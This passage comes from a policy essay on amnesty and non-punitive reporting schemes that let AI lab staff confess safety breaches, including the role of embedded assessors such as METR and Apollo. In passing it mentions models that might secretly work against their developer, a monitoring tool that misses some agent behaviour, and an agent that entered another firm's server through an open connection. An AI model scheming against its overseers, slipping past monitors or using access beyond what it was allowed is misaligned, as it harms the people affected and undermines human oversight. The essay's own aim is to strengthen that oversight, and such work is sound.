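### A window for old breaches

The standing scheme, with its five-day deadline, would give little help to someone who left a connection open last year. The company could add a 30-day window at the start for reporting breaches that happened before the announcement. That window would be an amnesty in the strict sense, while the standing scheme is non-punitive reporting.

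The company can offer more generous terms during an amnesty window than in the standing scheme, such as excusing deliberate shortcuts. It should announce the window only on the day it opens, because people who know about it in advance may take shortcuts. It should also say that it won't repeat the offer, and it should inspect more environments afterwards.

An amnesty window alone would be cheaper, since the company could dissolve the panel when the window closed, but it would not cover later slips. With a standing scheme alone, old dangers would stay hidden unless staff risked a disciplinary warning to report them. Running both costs more and requires two sets of rules, which staff may confuse.

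### Who should receive the report?

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Seal an environment within minutes | Writes the engineer's appraisal and may share the blame |
| Compliance team | Look for the same fault across teams | May open a misconduct case |
| Board | Overrule executives | Meets rarely and is far from daily engineering |
| Outside body | Withhold the name from the employer and compare companies | Needs access to secrets and can't order repairs |
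| Government office | Demand records or repairs where the law allows | May use the report in a case against the company or the reporter |

The best recipient for a report of an urgent fault is probably a safety team that is on call day and night and has no role in discipline. A board committee could take reports about executives. Transformer objected that OpenAI's earlier whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

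Government offices are poorly suited to receive reports of routine mistakes. OpenAI lets staff report to California's attorney general, whose office is now suing the company. An engineer who described a near miss to that office might give useful evidence to her employer's opponent, so she would have good reason to consult a lawyer first. The office may still be the right place to report that a company has ignored a serious danger.

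### Embedded assessors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside researchers as embedded assessors, who work inside a company to check its safety practices. Neither company appears to have asked them to receive staff concerns, though they might seem suited to the role because they have access to some company secrets and can't discipline staff.

Anthropic gave assessors more access to its staff. On 15 October it announced that six people from the non-profit METR had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If Anthropic's lawyers took the engineer's account under privilege, METR might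 be unable to read it.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. The day before the announcement of this arrangement, METR had proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Private interviews would help, but METR would choose whom to interview and what to ask, so an employee who alone knows about a problem also needs a way to start the conversation. In Reuters' account, Anthropic does not promise leniency to people who tell METR about their own breaches.

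OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
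- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Zvi points out that none of these tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The engineer's breach would therefore fall largely outside those tasks.

Access to staff is also limited. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce may speak only to pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied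 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Another of Apollo's terms could expose a source, because it lets Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the engineer were the only person who knew why a connection was open, asking OpenAI to confirm the reason would point to her. Apollo would protect her better by finding the open connection in the logs.

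The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say these terms retreat from Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for assessors. They have their own dispute with the company, but the published terms do include the limits on contact.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to an outside channel. To make it one, Anthropic would have to let any employee approach METR privately, promise not to try to identify the source, and extend its promise of leniency to what employees tell METR. Six people would also need time to handle reports. During the Hugging Face investigation, according to Mother Jones, the outside researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents with worse judgement than humans. This is a reason to want more first-hand accounts from staff, but it also suggests that assessors may have little time to hear them.

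Staff also need to believe the assessor is independent, because an engineer might reasonably hesitate to confess to a firm that has other business with her employer. Anthropic has named Accenture as another embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

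### Proposals for an independent channel

The 2024 Right to Warn letter requested an anonymous route that would also reach an independent organisation with relevant expertise, but it did not request leniency for people who report their own breaches. METR's proposal for private interviews would let staff speak confidentially, but it offers no such leniency either. The federal guide of October 2026 asks companies to share near misses with government units, so an employee would still have to tell her company first.

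An independent body modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System could take reports directly from staff and warn every company about the dangers they describe. Regulators would have to grant use immunity, meaning they could not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. Employers would have to promise leniency separately, because neither can bind the other. The body would find it harder than NASA does to hide its sources, because only a few companies train the most capable models, and a description of an unusual training method could identify both the company and the team.

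The body could publish general warnings, such as an instruction to check for connections left open after software installation, and keep the details confidential. Companies would learn less about the cause but could still seal their environments.

### Secrets, small teams and leak inquiries

Companies worry that outsiders will carry trade secrets to their competitors. Reuters's October report on the negotiations describes proposals to have company employees watch embedded assessors at work and to stop assessors from serving two companies at once. Having a company employee observe an interview would defeat the interview's purpose. Restricting assessors to one company at a time would protect secrets but make it harder for them to notice that two companies have the same fault.

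Compartmentalizing information is a less damaging safeguard. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information siloed within METR. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Some safety concerns involve trade secrets. An employee might worry that a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, but Anthropic normally withholds information about architecture from METR. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such information, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The employee would still have to ask permission from the people whose decision worried her. A company could avoid this by clearing at least one outside recipient in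 advance to hear about any subject.

Removing a reporter's name does little to protect her in a small team. Suppose 40 people can prepare test environments, six of them worked that week, and only one was on duty that evening. An anonymous report that gives the date would identify its author. The safety team could hide her identity better by inspecting all the environments at once and presenting this as a routine check, which takes more work but also finds other open connections. In an emergency, the team may have to act on her report immediately and be unable to hide her identity.

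Leak inquiries create a different conflict, because describing a risk to an outsider can be both a safety disclosure and a breach of secrecy. People will stop filing safety reports if leak investigators can read them, but if a report blocks an inquiry, someone who sold secrets could file one to protect themselves. The company could let the inquiry continue but bar investigators from the safety team's files and from messages to lawyers and regulators. Investigators should also record what evidence led them to a person, so that the panel can check whether it came from a safety report.

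### Three cases

The engineer qualifies if she phones the safety team when she remembers the open connection, even if the agent has already found it. She keeps her job and equity, nothing goes in her personnel file, and she doesn't have to name her teammates. If the company had warned her team the month before, the panel might call the open connection reckless, and the company could then discipline her using any logs that showed it. Either way, the firm whose server the agent entered could still sue.

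In the second case, a researcher finds that a monitoring tool misses one kind of agent behaviour. She describes the problem to a specialist at a non-profit without approval, then tells the safety team two days later. She qualifies for amnesty if she needed the specialist's help and revealed no more than the problem required. The company learns what she disclosed and can ask the specialist to keep it confidential. If she had also sent the model's design, or gone to a journalist, the panel would probably refuse amnesty, unless the law protected her. Excluding every outside conversation would make the company less likely to hear which trade secrets had been disclosed, even if it appeared to protect them better.

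An Anthropic employee who took a concern to an outside specialist might need no amnesty if the specialist belonged to METR's embedded team. If an OpenAI employee were not on the approved list, Apollo would have to involve the company before hearing her concern. Some employees who speak to outsiders may believe, as Balesni does, that they broke no rule. The clear procedures that Korbak and colleagues requested would help these employees more than an amnesty would.

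The third case is a manager who hid a failed safety test to meet a release date and told the two engineers who ran it to say nothing. The scheme excludes him from a full waiver because he falsified a safety record. Suppose that if he stays silent, he has a 30% chance of being found out and facing a penalty of 100. In the panel's published examples, managers who confess to this lose their post but keep their earned shares, which he counts as a penalty of 50. He stays silent because his expected penalty is then 30, which is less than the 50 for confessing.

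The scheme can still get the manager to confess if the two engineers might report him. They missed the deadline by keeping quiet for months, but they can still report and keep their jobs and equity, with at most a warning. Suppose this raises his chance of exposure to 60%. His expected penalty for staying silent is then 60, so he does better to confess and take 50. The expected penalty for hiding a test also rises from 30 to 50, so leniency for the engineers makes the next manager less likely to hide one. None of this happens if the engineers are too afraid of the manager to report, so they need a recipient outside his chain of command.

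### Measuring whether it works

The most useful measure is the share of independently detected errors that staff had reported, as used in the hospital studies. Suppose inspectors check 400 environments at random for open connections before the scheme starts and again a year later, and the share staff had reported rises from 20% to 50%. If the number of open connections has fallen from 40 to 24, the scheme seems to be working, but if it has risen to 60, the company should ask whether leniency has made people careless.

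The company should also count reports that revealed something its logs could not have shown, because a scheme adds little if staff confess only to events already under investigation. It should measure how long staff take to report an event and how long the company then takes to fix the problem.

The company could check whether it keeps its promise by comparing the pay, promotions, equity and departures of people who reported themselves with those of similar colleagues over two years. With 20 such people, one extra missed promotion would be weak evidence, so several companies would have to pool their figures. The panel could also publish how often it refused protection and how often the arbitrator reversed those refusals. A low refusal rate would be ambiguous, because people with difficult cases may never apply.

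An anonymous survey could ask whether staff know about the scheme and would use it for their own mistakes. The company has an interest in good results, so someone else should choose the sample of environments and check the count. METR's team at Anthropic already has much of the access it would need to do this.
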